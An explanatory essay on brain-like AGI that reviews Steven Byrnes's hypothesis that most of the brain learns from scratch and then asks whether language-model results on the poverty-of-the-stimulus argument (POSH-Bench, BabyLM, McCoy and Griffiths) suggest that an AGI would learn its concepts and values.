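# From learned language to learned values in brain-like AGI

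## What would it mean for a brain-like AGI to learn its language, concepts and values?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could figure things out and get things done in about as many areas as people can. Brain-like AGI is a proposed form that would learn and make decisions using algorithms similar to the human brain's. It interests AI safety researchers because it would pick up most of what it knows, and perhaps much of what it wants, after its programmers had finished writing the code.

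People have long debated how much of the human mind is learned and how much is innate. Many linguists have argued that the speech children hear contains too little information to explain the grammar they acquire, so some of their knowledge must be innate. Language models now write grammatical sentences after training on text, without programmers giving them the rules. If grammar, long a leading example of innate knowledge, can be learned, then perhaps a brain-like AGI would learn nearly everything else too, including its values.

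The fullest account of brain-like AGI comes from Steven Byrnes. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has yet invented. When pressed for a date, he says superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but that it could take less time or more.

### A child and a hot stove

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. In *Big picture of motivation*, another post in his series, Byrnes illustrates it with a child who touches a hot stove. The burn hurts, and a built-in rule in the child's reward function scores the pain as bad, whatever the child thinks about it. The next time the child's hand moves toward the stove, the idea of touching it seems bad before anything hurts. That reluctance comes from the value function, a learned estimate of future reward.

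The child also knows where the stove is, that the ring glows when it is hot, and that a parent will shout. This store of concepts and expectations is the world-model. Reinforcement learning is "model-based" when the agent uses such a model to plan, as the child does when working out how to reach the biscuits without touching the ring. In an "actor-critic" design, one part, the actor, proposes actions and another, the critic, judges them using the value function.

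A learner burned once by a stove could conclude that the danger lies in stoves, glowing things, kitchens, or reaching for anything while dinner is cooking. The burn is consistent with all of these lessons. A learner's inductive bias is whatever within it leads it to settle on one generalization when the data fit several.

A value function outputs numbers, and people disagree about how those numbers relate to values in the ordinary sense of what a person cares about and pursues. Byrnes also warns that the brain would probably not count as model-based or actor-critic under narrow textbook definitions. In textbooks, for instance, reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken, whereas he thinks that in a brain it also depends on the animal's thoughts. He presents the whole scheme as his current belief and does not claim that there is a consensus behind it.

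### How this differs from a language model

The language models of 2026 also learn, starting from random settings. In Byrnes's view, they differ from brain-like AGI because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. A model that can predict the next word a human would write can output that word, so its predictions directly become its behavior. A brain-like agent that had learned to predict what people say would still need a motive to say it. The difference is one of degree, since developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models after the long first round of training on text.

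Brains and language models also differ in when they learn. Adam Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, notes that a language model's knowledge stays fixed once training ends, while a brain keeps updating. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that will last beyond the next few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agrees. But Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

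Marblestone says that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or an explicit world-model, then Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

### Learning from scratch

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) sets out Byrnes's central hypothesis about the brain, which is that most of it starts out useless. In his sense, a system learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance would, and become helpful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. He compares such a system to a deep neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does, start at random values. The network outputs garbage at first and becomes useful as training adjusts the weights. For neuroscientists, he also compares it to memory, because the ability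 to recall things doesn't help an organism until it has something to recall.

Even a randomly initialized network has a learning algorithm, a way of computing outputs, an architecture and a set of learning rates, all chosen by someone, so this idea differs from the old doctrine of the blank slate. Byrnes thinks the genome supplies the same sorts of things to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and he doesn't insist that it supplies only a little. His definition would still allow fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex, although he doubts that the brain is like that.

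An exchange in the comments below the post shows how easily people confuse the two ideas. One reader argued from neuroscience that a learner probably needs strong prior assumptions to learn anything worthwhile. Byrnes answered with the example of convolutional networks, an image-recognition design that favors patterns among neighboring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The reader replied that this proved the opposite, because engineers had adopted the design when networks without such a bias did poorly. Both are right about the history, but Byrnes has the stronger case on the definition, because a convolutional network has a strong inductive bias and still learns from scratch, starting with random weights. Likewise, a learner could have a strong bias toward grammar-like structure and still start without knowing any words or rules.

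The other misreading is that learning from scratch favors nurture over nature. Byrnes disagrees partly because he thinks some regions of the brain do not learn from scratch, and those regions could hold any amount of instinct. He also argues that learning need not be about the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem innately recognizes a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird learns the whole song by trying, listening and improving, yet a biologist would rightly call the song innate. Similarly, saying that a brain-like AGI "learned" its values leaves open how much a built-in evaluator determined them.

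### Two subsystems

Byrnes says that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and he defines the first two broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. It calls the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

By his count, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, with the cortex and striatum accounting for about 80% and the cerebellum for about 10%. An earlier version of the post put the total at 96%, but he lowered it in 2024 after removing the thalamus and pallidum, which he had come to think he had included too readily. The percentage therefore measures the volume of regions he has classified on other grounds, not how much of human behavior or motivation is learned.

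Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the tedious, specific rules in tax software about which form goes with which state. In an animal, the rules concern which muscles to contract to vomit, or what to do when cold. A mouse apparently has a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes it run, a reflex that has to work the first time.

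The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain by supplying the reward function. Byrnes uses this to explain why humans and squirrels grow up so differently even though their cortices run roughly similar learning algorithms. In his admittedly oversimplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess with one reward signal and Go with another.

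The division predicts some duplication, which anatomists do find. Both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, process visual information. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to a dark, expanding blob overhead, so it cannot wire those neurons to the escape circuit. An innate reaction to a sight therefore needs an innate detector outside the part of the brain that learns.

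Readers may recognize the "lizard brain" of popular psychology here. Byrnes admits the resemblance but rejects the idea that evolution added newer layers of the brain on top of older ones. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

### How good is the evidence?

If the cortex starts out useless, whatever a newborn does competently must come from elsewhere. As evidence, Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson (1991), who held that mainly subcortical mechanisms control what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond.

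He warns that this literature can easily mislead. Two respected books report as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but babies may stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Behavior seen in young babies may also be learned, since a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and learning may begin in the womb.

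Even at face value, the newborn findings suggest only that the cortex contributes little at birth. The hypothesis requires that the cortex's later contributions be learned, which the findings do not show, since an organ can also mature late on a genetic schedule, as the reproductive organs do.

Where it applies, the argument from random wiring leads to a stronger conclusion. Several brain regions contain great numbers of tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many different ways and pass them on. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks that at the smallest scale, these cells connect to nearby inputs at random. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. If the mixing is random, no downstream neuron can have innate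 instructions for interpreting the result, so it has to learn, even if a head start would help the animal.

He concedes that he is unsure whether the experimental finding carries over from flies to vertebrates. The same reader who objected about prior assumptions doubted that it carries over to the cortex. The reader pointed out that neighboring cells in the cortex's input layer tend to respond to similar things, so a little random wiring between them would scramble less than Byrnes supposes. Neurons in the visual cortex also already responded selectively to the orientation of lines in animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had kept their eyelids closed. A footnote in Byrnes's post contains a possible answer, which is that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth might serve as practice data. That may be true, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to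 test, because any early competence can then count as the result of even earlier learning.

The reader eventually conceded that a program learning from scratch might well come to work much like an adult cortex, even if it took longer to get there because evolution gives real cortices a head start. This matters more for AGI than for neuroscience, because engineers could then build a brain-like AGI that learns from scratch whether or not human beings do.

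Byrnes himself is confident mostly because he has spent years trying to explain facts of psychology and neuroscience on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, and he reports that this keeps working. That is a reasonable basis for his own belief, but weak evidence for anyone who has not tried the same thing.

He finds it surprisingly hard to say where the field stands, because few neuroscientists have put the question in this form. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his likely allies. He counts among his opponents Joshua Tenenbaum's school of computational cognitive science and evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that natural selection equipped the mind with specialized modules. Others, who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", accept that the cortex resembles a machine-learning system but deny that it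 starts from random weights. They think evolution has already trained it and learning during life completes the training. If they are right, concepts or preferences could be present in the human cortex from the start, and the adult human mind would be weaker evidence of what a randomly initialized machine can learn.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, offers more recent support from cell biology. It draws on atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by the genes they express. In these atlases, neurons are most diverse deep below the cortex, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat much the same cell types, so adding neurons adds few new types, whereas in the steering regions the number of types climbs steeply with the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko's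 explanation is that a general-purpose learner grows by copying its parts, while each innate drive or reflex needs its own machinery.

The pattern in the mouse data is striking and fits Byrnes's division well. This evidence is less independent of him than it looks, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping with the writing. The data also cannot settle the dispute over pretraining, because trained and untrained networks have identical units and differ only in the strengths of their connections, which an atlas of cell types does not record. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it far from validated in its details.

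### From grammar to values

Byrnes reaches his view of the learning brain through neuroscience. Language models suggest another road to a similar place, and it runs in four steps:

1. A learner without innate rules of grammar can acquire grammar from experience.
2. If it can learn grammar, it can learn most other concepts the same way.
3. If it learns its concepts, it learns its values, because people value things like honesty or a cure for Alzheimer's disease under learned concepts.
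4. If it learns its values, then either nobody can say beforehand what they will be, or whoever controls the rewards and the training experience can steer them.

None of these steps logically implies the next. Grammar might be unusually easy to learn from text, and an agent can understand honesty without caring about it. Even the third step doesn't make values entirely learned, because in Byrnes's scheme the reward function is innate in animals and written by programmers in machines.

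Byrnes's writing contains arguments on both sides of the fourth step. He argues that programmers who wanted an AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease could not write code that points at that goal, because the concept would lie somewhere inside an enormous unlabeled structure the system had built itself, or early in training would not exist yet. But the programmers could put any code they liked into what he calls the "reward function slot" in the source code. He says nobody knows which code to put there, together with which training environment, so that the finished system cares whether people live or die.

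## How much of language can be learned with modest built-in biases?

The argument from learned language to learned values starts with the claim that a learner can pick up grammar without built-in grammatical rules. Language nativists doubt this because they think a child needs built-in knowledge or biases specific to language. Their best-known reason is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky has made in various forms since the 1960s.

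### Chomsky's argument, premise by premise

To turn "The man is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and says "Is the man tall?" A child who had heard many such pairs could infer at least two rules. One is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (auxiliaries are words like "is", "will" and "can"). Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. These rules give the same result on short sentences like this one, but different results on "The man who is tall is in the room." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

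The philosopher Gabe Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, breaks the argument into premises. For this example they run as follows:

1. Children come to know that English questions move the auxiliary of the main clause.
2. The speech they hear contains few or no sentences that would tell the two rules apart.
3. They have general-purpose learning abilities, such as noticing patterns and keeping track of statistics.
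4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, are not enough to arrive at the main-clause rule.
5. Something innate must therefore make up the difference.
6. Whatever makes up the difference is specific to language.

Chomsky thought the first-auxiliary rule was simpler because a learner can apply it by going through the words in order, whereas the main-clause rule requires some notion of clauses and subjects. A general-purpose learner should then settle on the wrong rule and ask, "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Dupre, children never make that mistake.

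Other versions of the argument concern what people know they can't say. Nobody turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell his car and?" Linguists call a phrase that blocks such a question an island. Children hear what people say, but hardly anyone tells them which sentences are impossible, so it is hard to see what in their experience would rule this question out.

Critics have attacked every premise. Some think that the speech children hear is richer than Chomsky supposed, or that general learning is more powerful. Others accept that children rely on something innate but deny that it is specific to language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello credits children with innate systems for recognizing patterns, understanding other minds and collaborating, none specific to grammar. Nativists and empiricists can therefore agree that a newborn's mind has plenty of structure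 and still disagree about whether any of it is specific to language. Dupre adds that the empiricist has more to prove, because the nativist needs only one piece of grammar that some child acquires without adequate evidence, while the empiricist has to show that every piece is learnable.

### What a trained model could prove

A language model starts without any rules of English. If it learned the main-clause rule after training only on the sort of sentences a child hears, that would undermine the fourth premise, because general learning would have been enough. Such a result, which philosophers call a possibility proof, would show that experience can teach the rule, but not that children learn it that way. The cleanest experiments remove sentences that give direct evidence for the rule from the training text, then test whether the model still learns it.

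*Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, a supplement to Dupre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, draws on work by Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman to set out the conditions such a proof must meet. The most obvious condition concerns the amount of data. By one estimate, children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, whereas developers train the largest models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That much text may make up for a model's lack of whatever children have innately.

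The model must also have no hidden bias toward human grammar, which is hard to check. Programmers don't write any grammar into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its attention mechanism links words that are far apart in a sentence, and engineers designed it with language in mind. Dupre notes that McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested several kinds of network and found no bias toward hierarchical rules like the main-clause one. Models trained on text do get a different kind of head start, because they never have to take what the linguist Howard Lasnik, quoted by Dupre, calls the big step in learning a language, from "noise" to "word". But children can see what people are talking about, which most of these models can't, although a few researchers have trained models on footage from a camera worn by a child.

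Finally, the model must acquire the same knowledge as a speaker, not just produce the same output, because Chomsky's argument concerns what people know about their language. A model might rank sentences correctly for reasons that have nothing to do with clauses. Researchers try to settle this by training a second program to detect grammatical properties in the network's internal activity, then altering that activity to see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. Dupre doubts that models will contain human-like grammars, because text reflects people's beliefs, intentions and slips as well as their grammar, and the most compact summary of that mixture need not keep the grammar separate.

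### POSH-Bench

To meet the condition on data, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, assembled English training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words. These sizes cover the range of estimates for what a child has heard by age five. A fourth set, of 100 million words, represents early adolescence. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, such as parents talking to their children and film dialogue. Most of the rest is simple writing.

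Their test, POSH-Bench, covers four phenomena that nativists have often relied on:

- **Question formation:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding**, which concerns what words like "herself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
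- ***Wanna*:** "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical, and "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, because speakers don't shorten "want to" when "who" is the person doing the laughing.

Linguists call two sentences like these a minimal pair. POSH-Bench has 500 pairs for each of nine subtypes. A model gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence as more predictable, so guessing would score 50%.

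To imitate a child who never hears the sentences that bear directly on question formation or binding, Yang and colleagues deleted those sentences from the three smaller sets. They left the 100-million-word set intact. For question formation, the deleted sentences were questions whose subject contains a relative clause, like the one about the tall man. These made up about 0.22% of sentences. At that rate, the 1.4 million sentences in the 10-million-word set would include roughly 3,000 of them. The true number is probably lower, because the filter was designed to err toward removing too much. Even so, such questions are more common than Chomsky implied when he suggested that a person could go through much of life without meeting one.

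The table gives the percentage of pairs that transformers got right. The last column gives the same figure for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences.

| | 10M words, filtered | 30M, filtered | 50M, filtered | 100M, unfiltered | 5-gram model, 10M, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
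| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

At 10 million words, the transformers scored significantly better than chance on all four tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. But the 5-gram model, which cannot represent a clause, did better than the transformer on question formation and about as well on *wanna*. A modest score on those two tests therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about sentence structure. The results for islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformer clearly beat the 5-gram model on both.

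Those averages combine very different scores. At 10 million words, the island score averages 93.7% on pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" with only 37.4% on a harder type, in which the question asks about something inside a relative clause. The sentences in the easy pairs differ only in "that" and "whether", so a preference for the more common word may explain part of the success. Binding scores are similarly split at 100 million words. The models scored 91.1% when the choice was between two people, such as the boy and the girl, but 55.1% when the sentence mentioned "the girl's dad".

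The models did worst on question formation, Chomsky's own example. At 100 million words they scored no better than chance, and adding data had, if anything, lowered the score. Putting the deleted sentences back made almost no difference (55.0% against 55.7% at 10 million words). Both sides have argued at length over how often children hear such sentences, but a lack of them was not what held these models back. Much more text did help. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger models in the study but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%.

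Yang and colleagues also compared child-oriented text with Wikipedia. In their statistical model, the child-oriented text had an advantage for question formation, binding and *wanna*, though the transformers trained on Wikipedia had higher raw scores on question formation at every size.

In the older experiments that Yang and colleagues collected, children aged about 3 to 4½ got 38% of complex questions right, and children aged 4½ to 6 got 80%. If Dupre is right that children never move the wrong auxiliary, their early errors must be of other kinds. On binding, children's accuracy rose from 57.5% at around age 4 to 89.4% at age 6. These percentages aren't directly comparable to a model's, because the children were acting out or producing sentences. But children improved steeply over a few years, while the models improved slowly on binding and not at all on question formation.

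### Adding a bias

A transformer may need only a modest bias to learn language. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases in models trained on 10 million words. They first trained some models on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They hoped this would prepare the models for clauses within clauses.

They limited the memory of other models to imitate a young child's. A transformer computes attention scores, which determine how much it uses each earlier word when it predicts the next. The researchers subtracted a penalty from each score, proportional to the word's distance, and multiplied the penalty by 0.6 after every pass through the data, so it had almost vanished after ten passes. These models relied mostly on nearby words at first and only gradually used whole sentences.

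The strongest bias used sentence structure. A parsing program worked out which words in each training sentence depended on which others, and training pushed the model's attention to follow those links. This is much more help than anyone supposes parents give their children.

On broad tests of grammar, the models with the structural bias did best, followed by those with the memory limit. On POSH-Bench the differences were small and inconsistent. The structural bias helped with binding and question formation but not with islands, which improved when the brackets and the memory limit were combined. Yang and colleagues suggest that human-like learning may require several biases together, or that other ways of building in the same biases would do better. They tested the biases only on the smallest data set, so the experiment can't show how much they would help a learner with a five-year-old's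 full experience.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (published in Nature Communications in 2025), gave a network a chosen bias more directly. They began with a Bayesian model, a program that assigns a prior probability to every possible pattern before it receives any data. Theirs gave higher probabilities to patterns it could describe with few building blocks, such as "one or more copies of AB". They sampled thousands of small artificial languages from this model. For each language, a copy of the network was trained on some strings and tested on others. They used the copy's errors on the test strings to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster. The resulting network had not been trained on any English, but it could learn certain kinds of pattern from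 a few examples.

On 56 new artificial languages, the prepared network learned almost as efficiently as the Bayesian model, while a network with ordinary random weights needed about ten times as many examples. On 8.5 million words of parents' speech, the advantage nearly disappeared. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, at 19.67 for the prepared network and 19.75 for the ordinary one. The bias mattered more when data was scarce. With a small network and one thirty-second of the speech, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. It also helped with sentences that contain several similar phrases in a row, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as expected, since repetition was among the building blocks. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a bias mainly helped with the patterns it resembled.

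*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network has no Bayesian prior at all. According to the comment, a prior would keep weighing simplicity against the data throughout learning, whereas here only the starting point differs. McCoy and Griffiths stop training after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued training, the network began to memorize its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

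They also object to the scoring, which uses only the 25 most frequent strings in a language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network had a perfect score. But it failed to match the number of Bs to the number of As once strings had more than 38 As, while the rule that the Bayesian model found works for any number.

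Well and colleagues are right that this is a weaker achievement than it looked. Still, starting weights that make some patterns easier to learn are an inductive bias, and the network did generalize well beyond its examples before it failed. The method is also a small working version of the "evolutionary pretraining" that some who disagree with Byrnes attribute to the cortex. McCoy and Griffiths say they use it as a tool and don't claim that humans got their biases this way.

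### What the BabyLM challenge has found

The BabyLM challenge is a contest, held yearly since 2023, to build the best language model from at most 10 or 100 million words of training text. Its most common test of grammar is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares leading entries from the first three rounds with related studies. The best model was GPT-BERT, which scored 81% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score about 90%.

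This is impressive for so little text, and it suggests that ordinary grammar needs neither trillions of words nor hand-written rules. Bazin and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude more than that. GPT-BERT trained partly by filling in gaps using the words on both sides, whereas people hear speech in order. A plain next-word predictor scored only 75% at 100 million words. Entrants may train on the same data repeatedly (the rules now allow ten passes), so a "100-million-word" model can process a billion words. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children.

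The models also tend to generalize from the surface of sentences. Another of the challenge's tests teaches models a distinction that fits both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries to the first challenge favored the surface rule, though the winner in the 100-million-word category slightly favored the grammatical one. Performance drops further on the rare constructions in Chomsky's arguments, as it did on POSH-Bench.

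Entrants have tried to copy the order in which children encounter language, from simple to complex. Sorting the text by hand in this way hasn't reliably helped, but adjusting training to the model's own progress has, for instance by training it less on words it already predicts easily.

It also makes no consistent difference whether models are trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and models learn differently, since child-directed speech seems to help children learn English. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive because, as they acknowledge, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little child-directed speech and still learn to talk.

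They conclude that these results refute neither Chomsky's argument nor its critics. Nearly all the evidence so far is from English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that this year's round would also have a category for Dutch and Chinese.

### Impossible languages

Andrea Moro and colleagues (2023) argue that linguists have identified impossible languages, which people could in principle use to communicate but children can't learn naturally. If language models learn these as readily as English, they must be learning differently from children, which would make them a poor guide to human language.

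In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the charge that language models will learn anything by training models on scrambled text. Some of their languages reversed strings of words, and others moved every second word to the front. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement reports that the models preferred languages that follow known human rules, which answered the charge. But the scrambled languages were grossly unnatural, and many learners that rely on nearby words would struggle with them. A more telling test would compare a rule that counts words with an equally complicated rule that uses phrases, since this is the distinction at issue in Chomsky's questions. Researchers have since studied subtler cases, including languages that are merely implausible by the standards of the world's languages (Tianyang Xu and colleagues, 2026).

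Dupre points out a tension in using language models against Chomsky. The models should learn human languages more easily than impossible ones, or they aren't relevant to human beings. But they must also have no built-in bias toward human language, or they can't show that language is learnable without one. Both are possible only if the preference for human languages comes from something more general, such as the way a learner compresses information.

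A 2026 study of word order offers a possible example. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". About 82% of the languages in one large survey similarly order the words describing a noun in a way that reflects their meaning, with the adjective closer to the noun than the number. In earlier experiments, people learned an invented language from phrases with only one describing word each. When they first had to combine two, they preferred this kind of order, even when their native language did the opposite.

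Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a comparable problem. They edited 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that every noun phrase they detected with two or more kinds of description kept only one. A model could read about "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never "two fluffy dogs". They tested the models on 150 pairs of sentences that put the descriptions in opposite orders. Models of three sizes assigned the human-like order a higher probability in 70% to 76% of the pairs.

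Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld don't know what explains the models' choices. They tested whether the models put a word next to the noun because the two often occur together, but the strength of that association predicted the choices hardly better than chance. The models also differed from people in that their preference was weakest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs", where people's is usually strongest. And a model trained on 100 million tokens of English has plenty of indirect evidence about English, so the study can't show that it would prefer the same order regardless of the language. Still, the models acquired a human-like preference that nobody had built in and that the training text didn't directly demonstrate.

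### Has Chomsky been refuted?

Steven Piantadosi, one of the creators of the Bayesian model that McCoy and Griffiths used, draws a much stronger conclusion from language models. He argues that they make so few grammatical errors that they now provide the best theory of human language. Chomsky's school separates syntax from meaning and posits innate structure to explain how children acquire syntax. Piantadosi thinks linguists should give up both assumptions, because language models show that a single system can learn syntax and meaning together without that innate structure. If he is right, the first premise of the poverty argument is also false, because children never learn the abstract rules it attributes to them.

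His critics include Roni Katzir (2023), and Veno Volenec and Charles Reiss (2025). Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla have also tested models on questions like "What did he file without reading?", which English allows although they seem to break the island rules. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 10 million words of parents' conversations with children hardly did better than chance on such exceptions.

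A model can also predict sentences well without explaining them. Linguists posited hidden structure to explain facts like the islands, and Dupre says that anyone who discards the structure must explain those facts another way. If a model avoids "What will Selim sell his car and?", that shows text can teach a learner to avoid it, but not why languages have such restrictions. Piantadosi may be right that linguists have described some of what people know too abstractly. The low error rate of models that have read trillions of words doesn't settle that question, because nobody disputes that a learner can do a great deal with that much text.

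### How modest is modest?

People who say that grammar can be learned with "modest" biases may mean that the biases take little code to write, that they favor some patterns without excluding others, or that they aren't about language. A bias can be modest in one of these senses but not in another. The bias in the parsing experiment only nudged the model's attention, but it was entirely about grammar and needed a separate program to supply it. A preference for nearby words takes little code and could help predict almost anything. A transformer's biases also take little code, and they allow an enormous range of patterns, but it is less clear that they are unrelated to language.

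Byrnes's hypothesis about the cortex doesn't require built-in biases to be modest in any of these senses, so a nativist about language could accept it. Conversely, a successful language model wouldn't show that the human cortex starts out useless.

With unlimited text, a learner can acquire the grammar in these tests without anyone building it in. GPT-5.4 chose the right sentence more than 90% of the time in all nine subtypes of POSH-Bench. With a child's amount of text, current models learn much of ordinary English grammar and some rarer patterns for which they saw no direct evidence, but nobody has trained one that matches a six-year-old on the cases Chomsky's argument is about. Researchers don't yet know whether children do better because of innate grammar, a more general bias, or something they get from living among people.

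For a brain-like AGI, the first claim matters more. Its programmers would not have to restrict it to what a five-year-old has heard, and they could add a bias if it learned too slowly. So they would have little reason to write rules of grammar by hand. The gap between children and models could matter more for values, because text is plentiful and the experiences that teach a person what to care about may not be.

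## Does learnable language show that other concepts are learned too?

A network can learn much of ordinary English grammar from text. Grammar and concepts might have quite different origins, though, so we need a reason to think the brain handles them alike before we infer that it could learn its ideas of balls, mothers and promises in much the same way. The usual reason is a hypothesis about the cortex.

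### One algorithm for many jobs

According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, even though an adult's cortex interprets sights and sounds, moves the limbs, understands speech and makes plans. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that anyone who accepts uniformity should also accept that the cortex learns from scratch, because one learning algorithm can do very different jobs if it gets different inputs and feedback. Engineers have trained transformers, for example, to write prose, draw pictures, compose music and control robots. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex could be so versatile if its abilities were innate.

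With learned language added, the argument runs as follows:

1. The same kind of algorithm serves vision, planning and language.
2. Language was the best candidate for innate content in the cortex.
3. Grammar turns out to be learnable without built-in grammatical rules.
4. The cortex therefore probably learns its other contents too.

Byrnes feels strongly that uniformity is basically right, though he says opinions differ. The cortex has three layers in some places and six or more in others, and one well-known map divides it into 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to running one program with different settings. He points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. This would be hard to explain if the two ran unrelated algorithms, just as there is no useful program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles.

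This is a good reason to think the different areas run related algorithms, but a weaker reason to think they learn everything they know. Uniformity is also compatible with evolutionary pretraining, because two copies of a transformer run the same algorithm even if one starts with random weights and the other with weights from earlier training.

### Why language may be a special case

Language models learn from unusually helpful material, because people who already had concepts wrote the text to be understood. They had already divided the world into words and put the words in a sensible order. By contrast, video from a camera on a toddler's head is mostly blur and views of things like carpet and elbows. Languages have also had to be learnable to survive, since any construction that children couldn't pick up would soon have died out, whereas physical facts such as gravity don't become simpler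 when babies find them hard to learn.

Learning language may also depend on concepts the learner already has. A child who learns the word "dog" might be attaching a sound to an existing idea. Psychologists have long argued that children expect a new word to name a whole object, such as a rabbit rather than its ear or its hopping. If that expectation is innate, some of a child's concepts could come from her genes even though she learned every word she knows. A language model lacks this expectation, but it trains on text written by people who had it.

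Finally, evolution has had far longer to build in a concept of an object than a rule about auxiliary verbs. Fish have needed to keep track of objects and other animals for hundreds of millions of years, while grammar is recent and unique to humans. Language was the best candidate for innate content only in the sense that the argument for it was the best known. Byrnes could reply that the older knowledge sits in the brainstem, outside the part of the brain that learns. That would save his hypothesis about the cortex, but we could then infer little about the older knowledge from the learnability of grammar.

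The argument doesn't work well in the other direction either. If researchers proved that children are born with rules of grammar, grammar could still be a one-off adaptation, and children could learn everything else from experience. The discovery would show that genes can put detailed content into the cortex, which would answer the objection that the genome couldn't do this. But researchers would still have to find out which other concepts, if any, the genome supplies.

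### Learning words from a child's point of view

Researchers can train a network on what a child sees and hears to test directly whether concepts can be learned. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of footage, about 1% of the child's waking life.

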